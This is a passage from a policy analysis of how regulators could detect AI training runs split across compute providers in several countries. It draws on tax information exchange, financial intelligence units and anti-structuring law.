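That is an advantage of measuring the rate, and Heim and colleagues recommend it for the same reason, but the rate doesn't link the jobs. An inspector in country A would find a 100-day job of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below A's reporting threshold. The rate shows only that the customer could train a reportable model at this site if it carried on for about a year. The same list would contain every customer with a few thousand H100s, including many that only run finished models for their users.

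With pooled records, the second algorithm can add the parallel jobs together if the same customer appears in all four countries and the sites exchange more data than D. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the legal threshold. If the jobs ran one after another, the total is the same, and the algorithm doesn't need traffic between the sites to link them. The authorities would then have a reason to examine the four jobs together and check whether the developer had declared them.

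Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report identifiers instead of customers' names. This works only if all four providers use the same identifier for the same company or can privately match different ones. The sequential test adds up a customer's successive jobs whether or not they trained the same model, so a company that trained four unrelated models in a row would be marked for inspection just like the developer in the example.

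### Why the pool needs small jobs

If providers had to report only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, the pool would contain none of the four jobs, and there would be nothing to add up. The pool needs a separate, lower collection threshold, above which a provider sends in a record. Reaching that threshold would not have to create any duty for the customer.

A run that just reaches the legal threshold stays out of the pool only if all its parts are below the collection threshold. The table shows how many parts that takes, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

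| Collection threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Rental cost | Parts needed to keep a 10^26 run out of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $140 million | At least 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $14 million | More than 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1.4 million | More than 100 |

A collection threshold of 10^25 would be enough for the example. Seferis and Fist's 10^24 leaves a larger margin, but it also covers customers who spend $1.4 million on computing, many of whom will have nothing to do with frontier AI. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted customer checks to begin at about the amount of computation used for GPT-4, so that only a handful of models would be affected. They warned that a threshold low enough to cover all AI models would burden the industry and gather too much information to be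 useful. A short job record requires less than a full customer check, so the two thresholds can differ. However, the usefulness of the pooled records still depends on how well the smallest ones identify the customer.

The policy writer Dean Ball objects to thresholds altogether. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, he argues that anyone who wants to avoid customer checks can use a published threshold to work out how finely to divide the work. He also points out that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies.

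Both points apply to a collection threshold as well, since it is also published and 10^24 FLOP will cost less than $1.4 million in a few years. But Ball was mainly concerned with rules that apply to one facility at a time. When an authority adds jobs together, a developer can no longer avoid the rules by staying below the regulatory threshold at each site, unless it also stays below the much lower collection threshold. Ball did not know whether developers could split a run across data centres owned by different companies, or across different kinds of chips, and he wasn't very worried about the leading AI companies trying it. Decentralised projects such as Covenant-72B have since combined machines from many contributors, though far below 10^26 FLOP.

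Heim and colleagues are more optimistic about thresholds. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the legal threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next generation over more than ten providers to keep each part below it. Finding that many with enough capacity, and doing so unnoticed, would be hard. This argument is good when a run is far above the threshold, but the example run exceeds it by only 9%, so two providers would be enough.

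### The problem of innocent pairs

Adding up jobs by customer works if the customers' identities match. If they don't, an authority has to compare the jobs themselves, looking for similar hardware, related dates and traffic between the sites. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of jobs. Suppose the pool holds 2,000 large jobs. The number of pairs is:

2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000

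If the comparison wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs, the authority gets about 2,000 false matches. The example run has four jobs, so it has six true pairs. Even if the authority finds all six, only about one in 330 flagged pairs is a true pair. To cut the false matches to six, it would need an error rate of about three in a million.

The 0.1% rate is an assumption and may be too low. Existing detectors have higher error rates, although they look at one job or one building at a time, which is a different and probably easier task. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine routine readings from each chip, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in 1,404 test runs, but misclassified 3.06% of the non-training runs as training. *Detecting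 AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which tries to recognise training from a data centre's electricity use, sets its detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, comparing 2,000 jobs in pairs would produce between 20,000 and 61,000 false matches.

An authority could start with matching pairs that have an owner in common or exchange data, and drop any group whose total computation is below the legal threshold, rather than investigate every match. It could also look for larger groups, because each job in a run split four ways should match the other three, which rarely happens by accident. There are about 660 billion ways to choose four jobs out of 2,000, but if false matches are independent and occur in 0.1% of pairs, the chance that all six pairs in a group match falsely is one in 10^18. The authority could therefore expect practically no false groups of four.

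However, errors won't be independent, because unrelated companies that rent the same chips, use the same software and start work when a new data centre opens will resemble each other in several respects. A run split between only two countries also produces just a single pair, so there is no larger group to look for.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to each one. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate in classifying single jobs may be far too high if a provider reports the customer to a regulator each time. Seferis and Fist are less concerned because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. That is reasonable for a handful of very large jobs, but their own limit of 10^24 FLOP would bring in many more. A few hundred false matches are manageable if the first response is to search the developers' notifications, but not if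 it is an on-site inspection.

### Hidden owners and resellers

Seferis and Fist's second algorithm runs once for each customer. If four companies with the same hidden owner rent the four sites, it treats them as four customers with one job each and doesn't add the jobs together.

The usual remedy is to record the beneficial owner. Egan and Heim list what a provider could ask for, modelled on the rules for banks. The list includes the company's proof of incorporation, directors and tax number, and each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, nationality and official identity number. Under the US definition they use, a beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Customers should have this information ready, because their banks will already have asked for it.

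Egan and Heim also want providers to find out, where relevant, who a customer sublets computing power to. Without this information, a developer that rents through a different reseller in each country doesn't appear in the records, and a reseller with forty unrelated clients looks like a single customer using a huge amount of computing power. The US rule on remote access already makes some data centres ask who is behind their customers, but only to find companies tied to China and the other listed countries.

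Ownership checks are far from reliable. US authorities have long had trouble with shell companies even though banks must identify their customers' owners, and Heim and colleagues expect AI tools to make forged documents more convincing. They argue that providers can still investigate each frontier-scale customer thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients, because there are very few of them. Investigating every customer this way becomes less realistic as the collection threshold falls.

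Traffic records can help link jobs when ownership records fail to, because data moves between the sites no matter who signed the contracts. In a parallel split, an authority could notice that four apparently unrelated customers are constantly exchanging data. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and IP addresses might reveal such a run, at least if providers share them. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could exchange such information among themselves, although US antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. In a sequential split, there is little traffic, so the owner remains the most important link between the jobs.

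### Developers that own their data centres

Several of the largest AI developers train on their own machines or have close financial ties to a compute provider. In these cases, no independent company writes an invoice or keeps a job record, and the operator shares the developer's interest in under-reporting. Heim and colleagues say the rules should treat a developer's internal use like a rental, with the developer counted as its own customer. They also think such companies need extra scrutiny, possibly including direct inspections.

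*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator proves what most of its chips were doing. If the unexplained chip time is too little for a prohibited run, the inspector doesn't need to identify the remaining jobs.

For a split run, this only works if someone adds up the unexplained chip time from all the sites. Suppose the owner of a site with 8,000 H100s can account for 80% of the chip time over 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the other 20% is enough for 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the legal threshold, so an inspector might well be satisfied. But if the same company has twenty such sites in different countries, the unexplained time is enough for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. National authorities would have to pool their figures on unexplained chip time as well as their job records.

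The same paper also mentions that having only slow links to the outside would prove that a group of chips is not part of a larger parallel run. Low-communication training weakens this argument because it was designed for slow links. To rule out such training, the limits on a group's connections would have to be much stricter than those that would stop conventional training.

### Faint traffic and small sites

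The parallel test in Seferis and Fist's second algorithm counts jobs at two sites as connected once the sites have exchanged a set amount of data, D. Seferis and Fist would calculate D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety.

One copy of a model with 671 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is about 1.3 terabytes. A site in a conventional run that sent one copy in each of 235,000 exchanges would send around 315,000 terabytes. If the limit, D, is a thousandth of that, or 315 terabytes, a low-communication run that exchanged updates 500 times less often would still send about 630 terabytes, twice the limit. Seferis and Fist add that the exchanges would come at regular intervals and that a training job normally has little reason to send data outside.

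Some of this is out of date. The low-communication experiments they cite used models of up to about a billion parameters, and they doubted that the approach would scale. Covenant-72B is about seventy times larger, and its contributors compressed their updates and exchanged them less often, so D would need to be considerably lower. More legitimate jobs would then exceed it, which brings back the problem of false matches. Outside traffic is also less suspicious now that large companies openly train across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask the regular pattern too.

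Seferis and Fist say their method fails when sites train in parallel with almost no communication between them. Such training would be even harder to detect if the parts were also very small. They recommend that governments follow the research closely and say that checks built into the chips may become necessary.

It is also uncertain how well providers can recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole approach would fail if customers could pass training off as something else. Their classifier did well overall, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads that it had not seen before. They tested it on machines with no more than eight chips, so its performance on a site with 8,000 chips is unknown. Seferis and Fist partly solve this problem for very large jobs, because their first algorithm flags anything above 10^24 FLOP whether or not it looks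 like training. Better classifiers would then mainly help to rule out innocent jobs.

Small sites are a more serious difficulty. Robi Rahman, one of the two researchers behind the classifier, concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost. This result comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest published experiments, and Rahman calls the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

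The political scientist Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites as the strongest sceptic, goes further and argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. His argument is persuasive if the aim is to find every training run on every machine. An authority looking only for runs above 10^26 FLOP has an easier task, because those runs need tens of millions of chip-hours wherever they take place.

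### Chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections

Because job records can miss small or privately owned sites, Rahman recommends combining several other sources. One is a chip registry, in which owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap advanced chips. A run over many sites needs more chips in total, which makes it harder for the developer to keep them out of the registry. An authority could also use the registry to identify chips that had no job records, which would be particularly useful when developers own their data centres.

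Some proposals would also have chips confirm their location. A server at a known location would send a chip a coded message, and the time the chip took to reply would set a maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. But current chips lack this function, and many could not be upgraded. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips remain in use. A run could also combine older unregistered chips with newer registered ones.

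Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. A run across many sites requires people to buy, install and maintain the machines at each site, and any of these people could report it. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of chip export violations, and Rahman would extend these rewards to reports of unauthorised training runs. He rates such programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach or protect insiders in another.

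The third source is short-notice inspections, like those the United States and Russia have carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. Evidence found at one site may lead inspectors to the rest of the run. Rahman advises coordinating inspections across all suspected sites instead of visiting them one by one. In the four-country example, four governments would have to act at the same time, and each would first need a reason to suspect the site on its own territory.

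## How do tax authorities exchange account data, and what has it achieved?

Tax authorities have long had a similar problem. Someone who lives in France and keeps money in Switzerland owes French tax on the interest, but only the Swiss bank has the records. If the same person has accounts in four countries, no local authority sees the total. To deal with this, more than 100 governments now send each other account data every year. Economists have studied the results, and they are some of the best evidence on what sharing customer records across borders can achieve.

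### The tax convention

The main legal basis is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets international tax standards, developed it with the Council of Europe in 1988, and a 2010 amendment opened it to many more countries. More than 150 jurisdictions now take part, including all G20 members and the major financial centres, according to the OECD. New members are still joining. Zimbabwe ratified the Convention in August 2026, and it enters into force there in December, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

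Governments could not use this treaty to send each other computing records, because it covers only the taxes that each party lists. Germany, for example, had to file a notification in August 2026 to add its global minimum tax.

Many countries also have bilateral tax treaties with an article on exchanging information, but building a whole network this way is laborious. In *The End of Bank Secrecy* (2014), Johannesen and Zucman calculate that 52 tax havens (places that attract foreign money with low taxes and secrecy) would need about 11,000 treaties to cover every country and territory.

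The Convention provides for three forms of exchange. In exchange on request, one authority asks another for specific information. In spontaneous exchange, an authority passes on information it has found that it thinks a counterpart should know. Automatic exchange sends data in bulk on a fixed schedule, but only between parties that have separately agreed to it (International Tax Review, *Monaco joins convention on tax assistance*). The treaty also lets officials take part in tax examinations abroad, examine the same taxpayer in two countries at once and help each other collect unpaid tax.

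### Why a request needs a suspect

Before automatic exchange, tax authorities mostly had to request account data from each other. The information had to be "foreseeably relevant" to enforcing their tax laws, a test meant to prevent speculative searches. Under the treaties that Johannesen and Zucman studied, a request had to concern specific taxpayers, and the authority needed a well-documented suspicion that they were evading tax. France, for example, could not ask Switzerland for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts.

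Exchanging data on request works badly against evasion that nobody has noticed. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, or roughly two per treaty a year. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

A similar test would cause the same difficulty in the four-country example. The authority in country A can find out who rented the chips there, but it has no evidence that the customer broke a rule, and no reason to ask B, C and D rather than any other country with large data centres. The records in those three countries would justify a request, but the authority can't get them without already having grounds to ask.

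Requests are still useful once an authority has a lead. Developing countries sent 4,659 requests in 2024, 43% more than the year before, according to the trade publication RegFollower, even though they were already receiving data on 53 million accounts through automatic exchange. One likely reason is that bulk data shows authorities whom to ask about, and they can then request the details.

### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

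The United States introduced automatic exchange on a large scale with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. It requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, companies paying it interest, dividends or certain other income from American sources must withhold 30% of the payment. A bank could avoid this by giving up its American investments, but few international banks can afford to. The first exchanges took place in 2015.

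Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), under which states automatically exchange data on accounts held by each other's residents. The first group of countries had their banks collect data from January 2016 and exchanged it in September 2017. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review of the standard's first decade for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris.

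Suppose a woman who lives in Denmark owns a holding company that opened two accounts at a bank in Luxembourg before the country adopted the CRS. One account holds $150,000 and the other $120,000.

1. The bank adds up the accounts. The standard exempts older company accounts worth less than $250,000, and each of these would qualify on its own. But the bank must combine accounts at the bank and its affiliates if its computer systems can link them, for example by a client number. The total is $270,000, so the exemption doesn't apply.
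2. The bank asks whether the company is "active" or "passive", and checks the answer against what it knows. A company is active if less than half its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half its assets produce such income. This one only holds investments, so it is passive.
3. For a passive company, the bank has to identify the controlling persons, the people who ultimately own or control it. It finds the woman and establishes that she is resident in Denmark for tax purposes.
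4. The bank reports her identity, the balances and the investment income to Luxembourg's tax authority.
5. Luxembourg sends the data to Denmark in September of the following year, and Danish officials can compare it with her tax return.

The bank only adds up accounts within its own group. If she also had money at an unrelated bank in Singapore, neither bank would know about the other's account. Only Denmark would receive both reports and be able to combine them. Parrinello points out that nobody outside the two countries involved can currently observe an exchange.

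A country can normally receive data only if it can also collect and send it. This gives governments a reason to take part, but shuts out some developing countries whose tax administrations cannot yet meet the standard. Some places with no income tax send data without asking for any in return.

Denmark can't audit a bank in Luxembourg, so it depends on Luxembourg to make the bank report correctly. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an international body with more than 170 members, reviews whether members have the necessary laws, send the data on time and enforce the rules. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* reports that reviewers rated 21 jurisdictions "Non-Compliant" because of fundamental deficiencies, and that a second round of reviews covers 99 jurisdictions, with the first results due in 2026.

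Enforcement seems to matter a great deal. Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues, who found that strong enforcement by tax havens increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73%. Where enforcement was weak, they found no response to the CRS.

### Extending the standard to crypto-assets

The original CRS did not cover crypto-assets. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) covers them in a similar way. Crypto exchanges and wallet providers report their users and transactions to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the users' home countries.

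As of January 2026, 76 jurisdictions had committed to the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Global Crypto Tax Transparency Drive Gains Pace as 48 Countries Commit* (2026), 48 of them are in the first group, 27 plan to start exchanging data by 2028, and the United States should follow in 2029. The first group is due to start exchanging in 2027, although Parrinello gives the date as 2028. The trade publication Unlock Blockchain reported that Argentina, El Salvador, India and Vietnam had yet to confirm that they would join.

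In June 2025, the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed 52 jurisdictions in the 2027 group, including Canada and Switzerland. Those two have since moved to the 2028 group. Adding a new kind of record therefore takes years, even with the CRS as a model and an existing network of tax authorities.

### Where the deposits went

Researchers cannot observe hidden accounts directly, so most early studies used data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much residents of one country hold in another country's banks. If secrecy attracts some of this money, deposits in a tax haven should fall once it agrees to share information.

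Johannesen and Zucman tested this after the financial crisis, when the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 information treaties. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of 2009, nearly a third of them with other havens. The study followed deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011 and compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, using this regression:

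log(deposits) = α + β × signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error

The variable "signed" is 1 once the two countries can exchange information and 0 before. The pair effect accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and the quarter effect accounts for events that affected all pairs, such as the crisis. In pairs of a haven and a non-haven, β was −0.1156, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11% (e^−0.1156 − 1 ≈ −0.109).

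The data don't show who owned the deposits, and some belonged to companies that weren't evading tax. If tax evaders owned half the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, they withdrew about 22% of their money.

But most of the money seems to have gone to other havens. After each additional treaty a country signed, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, with no such rise in havens that had one. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's requirements, and its deposits grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15%. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. In one case, secret recordings captured a wealth manager advising one of France's richest people to move two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

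Automatic exchange appears to have had a larger effect than exchange on request. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019), an OECD study, used data on up to 47 jurisdictions from 2000 to 2019. Deposits fell by 9% to 10% after agreements to exchange on request, close to Johannesen and Zucman's result. They fell by a further 22% when automatic exchange began in 2017 and 2018, or 17% after accounting for FATCA. An IMF working paper by Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) also found a significant effect for automatic exchange but none for exchange on request.

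Total deposits in the financial centres that O'Reilly and colleagues studied fell by $410 billion, or 24%, between 2008 and 2019. More than half of the fall came by mid-2011, after the financial crisis, and the researchers say they cannot determine precisely how much was due to less tax evasion. Using a different list of havens, Johannesen and Zucman found no overall fall up to 2011, so the early decline may depend partly on which places count as havens. The drop after automatic exchange began is more convincing evidence of an effect, because O'Reilly and colleagues did not find the same pattern in countries that were not financial centres.

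The United States does not take part in the CRS. It receives data on Americans' foreign accounts under FATCA but does not give other countries equivalent data on their residents' American accounts. In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) looked for money moving to the United States, using quarterly data from the end of 2014 to September 2017 and the exact dates on which countries introduced the standard. They compared havens with other countries before and after each haven passed its CRS law, then compared the United States with other non-havens after the rules took effect.

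Deposits in the havens fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion, relative to the other countries. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion. In the journal version, Casi and colleagues put the fall in the havens at 11.5%. The increase in the United States was larger than the fall in the havens, which suggests that some of the money came from elsewhere. Country totals cannot show why individual depositors moved their money, but the timing fits the idea that some chose the one big financial centre outside the system, and the US increase lasted throughout the period studied.

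### How much is still hidden

Later studies used the exchanged reports themselves. For *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched every report that foreign banks had sent to Denmark with data on the whole population's income, wealth and cross-border transfers. They estimate that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, the tax that Danes would otherwise have failed to pay on money abroad.

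The largest part of this came from people bringing undeclared money home. Others started to declare their foreign income, and audits based on the new reports caught some of the people who did neither. So the system worked mostly because people expected the tax authority to find out about their accounts.

Denmark has a capable tax administration and unusually good data. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's summary of the Danish work, the researchers warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, especially in developing countries with less capacity to process the reports.

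The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion has fallen worldwide by a factor of about three in ten years. The report's scenarios for untaxed wealth draw on the Danish results, so its estimate does not independently confirm them. Parrinello's more recent review puts offshore financial wealth at 7% of world GDP. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90% of such wealth.

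The reports miss a good deal of offshore wealth. Parrinello's preliminary estimate is that tax havens report about 40% less wealth than they hold. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, Boas, Collin and colleagues compared CRS totals from 26 countries with estimates of offshore wealth. In the countries with the most detailed data, the reports covered between 38% and 93% of the estimated wealth. They also found that the quality of the data had improved substantially.

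Much of the gap involves companies. Parrinello describes a sample of 16 countries in which companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to active companies, and banks do not have to identify the owners of such companies. Tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of accounts in individuals' own names to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Great Britain they could match only 60% of passive entities to their true owners.

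Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, show how this happens inside one bank. They analysed leaked data on more than 37,000 accounts at an Isle of Man bank, covering about 4,500 customers from 2007 to mid-2019. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, because that duty fell on smaller firms, such as investment advisers and trust companies. The clients themselves may have controlled some of these firms.

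The bank reported only half of the remaining 19%. Exemptions explained why another 32% of that wealth went unreported, including those for older company accounts and for active companies based in the Isle of Man or in countries outside the CRS. Bomare and Collin could not explain the last 18%, and they stress that the bank may have had information they lacked. On these figures, the bank reported less than a tenth of the wealth that participating countries' residents kept there, though other firms may have reported part of the rest. The bank reported almost all accounts in people's own names, so the gaps mainly helped clients who used companies.

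People also moved money into assets the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate, according to research that Parrinello cites. Others bought citizenship in another country, which can lead a bank to send its report to the wrong government.

### What would work for computing records

The CRS's standard form would be easy to copy. Under the CRS, banks report the same items in the same format, and compute providers could report customers, chips, dates and estimated FLOP the same way. But the CRS timetable would be too slow. If a developer trained a model from 1 January to 10 April 2027, regulators following that timetable would exchange the records in September 2028, about 17 months after the run ended.

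Adding up related accounts is also a good model. A provider could combine all of a customer's jobs across its data centres and affiliates before deciding whether to report, so a developer could not avoid the collection threshold by opening several accounts.

Authorities would also need to trace companies to their owners to detect split training runs, but the tax results suggest that they would often fail. Suppose four shell companies rent the four sites in the example, and authorities have a 60% chance of tracing each one to the developer, the rate for passive entities in Denmark and Great Britain. They would need to trace all four, because any three jobs total 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the four attempts are independent, the chance of tracing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. The odds might be better in practice, because finding two related jobs would give an authority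 a reason to look for more.

An exchange of computing records should not copy the exemption for active companies. The exemption makes some sense for tax, since a factory is harder to move abroad than a share portfolio. But almost any company that trains AI models is an active business, so the exemption would hide the owners of the customers the exchange is meant to monitor.

The Isle of Man study strengthens the case for extra scrutiny of developers that train in their own data centres. Parrinello, Bomare and Collin want banks to report every account they hold, so that clients can no longer control the firms that report on them. That remedy would not work for these developers, because they have no outside provider to take over the reporting.

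Tax residence is the hardest part of the CRS to copy. A bank knows where to send a report because the account holder normally has a home country that is entitled to tax the income, but a training run has no such country. The obvious substitute is the country where the customer is based, but much would then depend on how a developer sets up its companies, as the table shows. The table assumes that, as under the CRS, providers do not look through active companies. Country E is a fifth participating country.

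| Who rents the chips in A, B, C and D | Where the records go | Largest total any one authority sees |
|---|---|---|
| One company based in E | E | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One company based in A | A, which already has its own record | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Four subsidiaries, each based where it rents | Nowhere, because every customer is local | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Four companies based in four other countries | Four different authorities | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

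Companies often do business abroad through local subsidiaries, so a developer could escape such an exchange without trying to. Sending every record to the ultimate parent's country would fix this if providers could identify the parent. But then A, B, C and D would learn nothing about the total, even though each hosted part of the run.

The parent's country might also have little reason to act. A tax authority can use a report to collect money, but a government that learns of an undeclared training run by one of its own leading companies may gain nothing by enforcing the rules, even though the model could put people anywhere at risk. The countries that host the data centres, those where the developer sells the model and those that fear its misuse all have some claim to the record, and tax law has no rule for choosing among them.

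## How do financial intelligence units pass on suspicions across borders?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national body that receives reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the useful ones to police, prosecutors or foreign counterparts. FIUs share only selected suspicions, whereas tax authorities under automatic exchange send each other details of every reportable account, whether or not anyone suspects the owner. Banks are the best-known source of reports to FIUs, but EU law also covers crypto companies, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals, according to Mondaq's *From Action To Acceleration* (2026).

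A suspicion crosses a border only if a bank finds a transaction odd enough to report and the FIU decides that it concerns another country. Most customers' data therefore never leaves the bank. A case can begin with something a bank employee noticed, so authorities don't need a suspect in advance. But a transaction that looks normal to the bank isn't reported. This is a serious drawback for finding split training runs, because each of the jobs in countries A, B, C and D looks normal to its provider.

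### One case from start to finish

Suppose a furniture importer in Zurich receives $900,000 in one week from three companies it has never dealt with, and sends nearly all of it to an account in Singapore. Its bank asks for invoices, finds they don't match the payments, and files a report with the Swiss FIU.

The FIU's analysts look for earlier reports on the same people and search company registers, police data and public sources. If they need more account statements, they ask the bank. They still can't tell who controls the account in Singapore, so the Swiss FIU asks its counterpart there. The two can communicate over the Egmont Secure Web, a protected network for members of the Egmont Group. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* describes the group as a global organisation of 186 FIUs.

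If the Swiss FIU wants an answer, it sends a request. Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), the request should describe the case, explain its link with Singapore, and state why the FIU is asking and how it will use the reply. It should also be specific and no broader than necessary. In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) tells FIUs to avoid "fishing expeditions". Singapore's FIU should run any search it could run for a case of its own, and the Egmont Group's principles encourage it to send at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days.

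If the Swiss FIU has nothing to ask but thinks Singapore should know about the payments, it can make a spontaneous disclosure, which needs no reply. Singapore should still try to report back if the information leads to a successful investigation or prosecution.

An FIU that asks several counterparts at once has to explain what links the case to each country. An authority in country A with an unexplained computing job would therefore face the same obstacle as under the tax treaties, unless traffic records linked the site in A to the sites in B, C and D. A spontaneous disclosure would require less evidence, but the authority would still have to guess which countries could use the information.

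### Reciprocity, permitted use and consent

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the worldwide standards against money laundering. The FATF's *Recommendation 40*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, calls on countries to cooperate both when asked and on their own initiative. They should have a legal basis for cooperating, use clear channels, and promptly negotiate any agreements they need with a wide range of foreign counterparts. According to Better Regulation's *Interpretive Note to Recommendation 40* (2023), authorities that request information should say how they expect to use it and, if asked, report back on whether it was useful.

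Under the Egmont principles, exchange rests on reciprocity, so an FIU may refuse a counterpart that offers nothing in return or repeatedly cooperates badly. It may also refuse one that can't keep the information safe. But it is not allowed to refuse just because banks have a duty of secrecy, the case also involves tax, or the counterpart is a police unit rather than an administrative office.

Strict reciprocity would suit computing less well than finance. A country without large data centres has no job records to offer, even if developers sell their models there. It might be able to offer ownership records for the companies that rent the chips, but only if the rules let it trade one kind of data for another.

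The recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the sender supplied it, and needs permission for any other use. This rule would be essential for job records, because they are commercially valuable and other parts of government would want them. Without it, if A sent B a record to help find an undeclared training run, B's officials could use the record to enforce export controls or to tell a domestic developer what a rival was renting.

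The recipient also needs the sender's consent before it passes information to the police or another authority. The sender should grant consent quickly and as broadly as possible, and the recipient may assume consent for the authorities named in its request unless the sender explicitly refuses. The sender may refuse if, for example, passing on the information could harm a criminal investigation or would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of the sender's state. A government that wanted to shield its leading AI company could interpret the exception for state interests very broadly.

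Sources disagree on whether these rules are binding. The Egmont Group says its principles are, and it can put a member that breaks them through a compliance process. The *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026), from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), calls them non-binding. These descriptions can both be right, because the principles are conditions of Egmont membership, not law that a court would enforce.

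### Why splitting a deposit is a crime

The United States has long used both reports of suspicion and a fixed rule for cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must treat several deposits as one if they know the deposits are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report of $11,000. If the branches belong to different banks, neither bank files a report, because neither knows about the other deposit.

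Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code covers that gap by making it a separate crime to structure transactions to evade the report, or to help someone else do so. The offence applies even if the money is legal and the deposits are spread across several banks and days. The basic maximum sentence is five years in prison.

It is hard to prove that someone split up transactions to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still show that the defendant knew of the reporting rule and meant to avoid a report.

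The law against structuring has also hurt people whose money was legal. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected structuring. Where reviewers could trace the money, it came from a legal source in about nine cases out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

### A structuring rule for computing

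A one-day period would be useless for training runs. To perform 10^25 FLOP in a day at 40% utilisation, a customer would need about 293,000 H100s, roughly the whole of one of the largest data centres. Over 18 months, the time within which Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish, about 535 H100s would be enough. An equivalent rule could therefore read:

1. A compute provider adds up all jobs from the past 18 months, at all its data centres, that it knows or should know it ran for the same customer or beneficial owner. If they total at least 10^25 FLOP, it sends the authority a job record.
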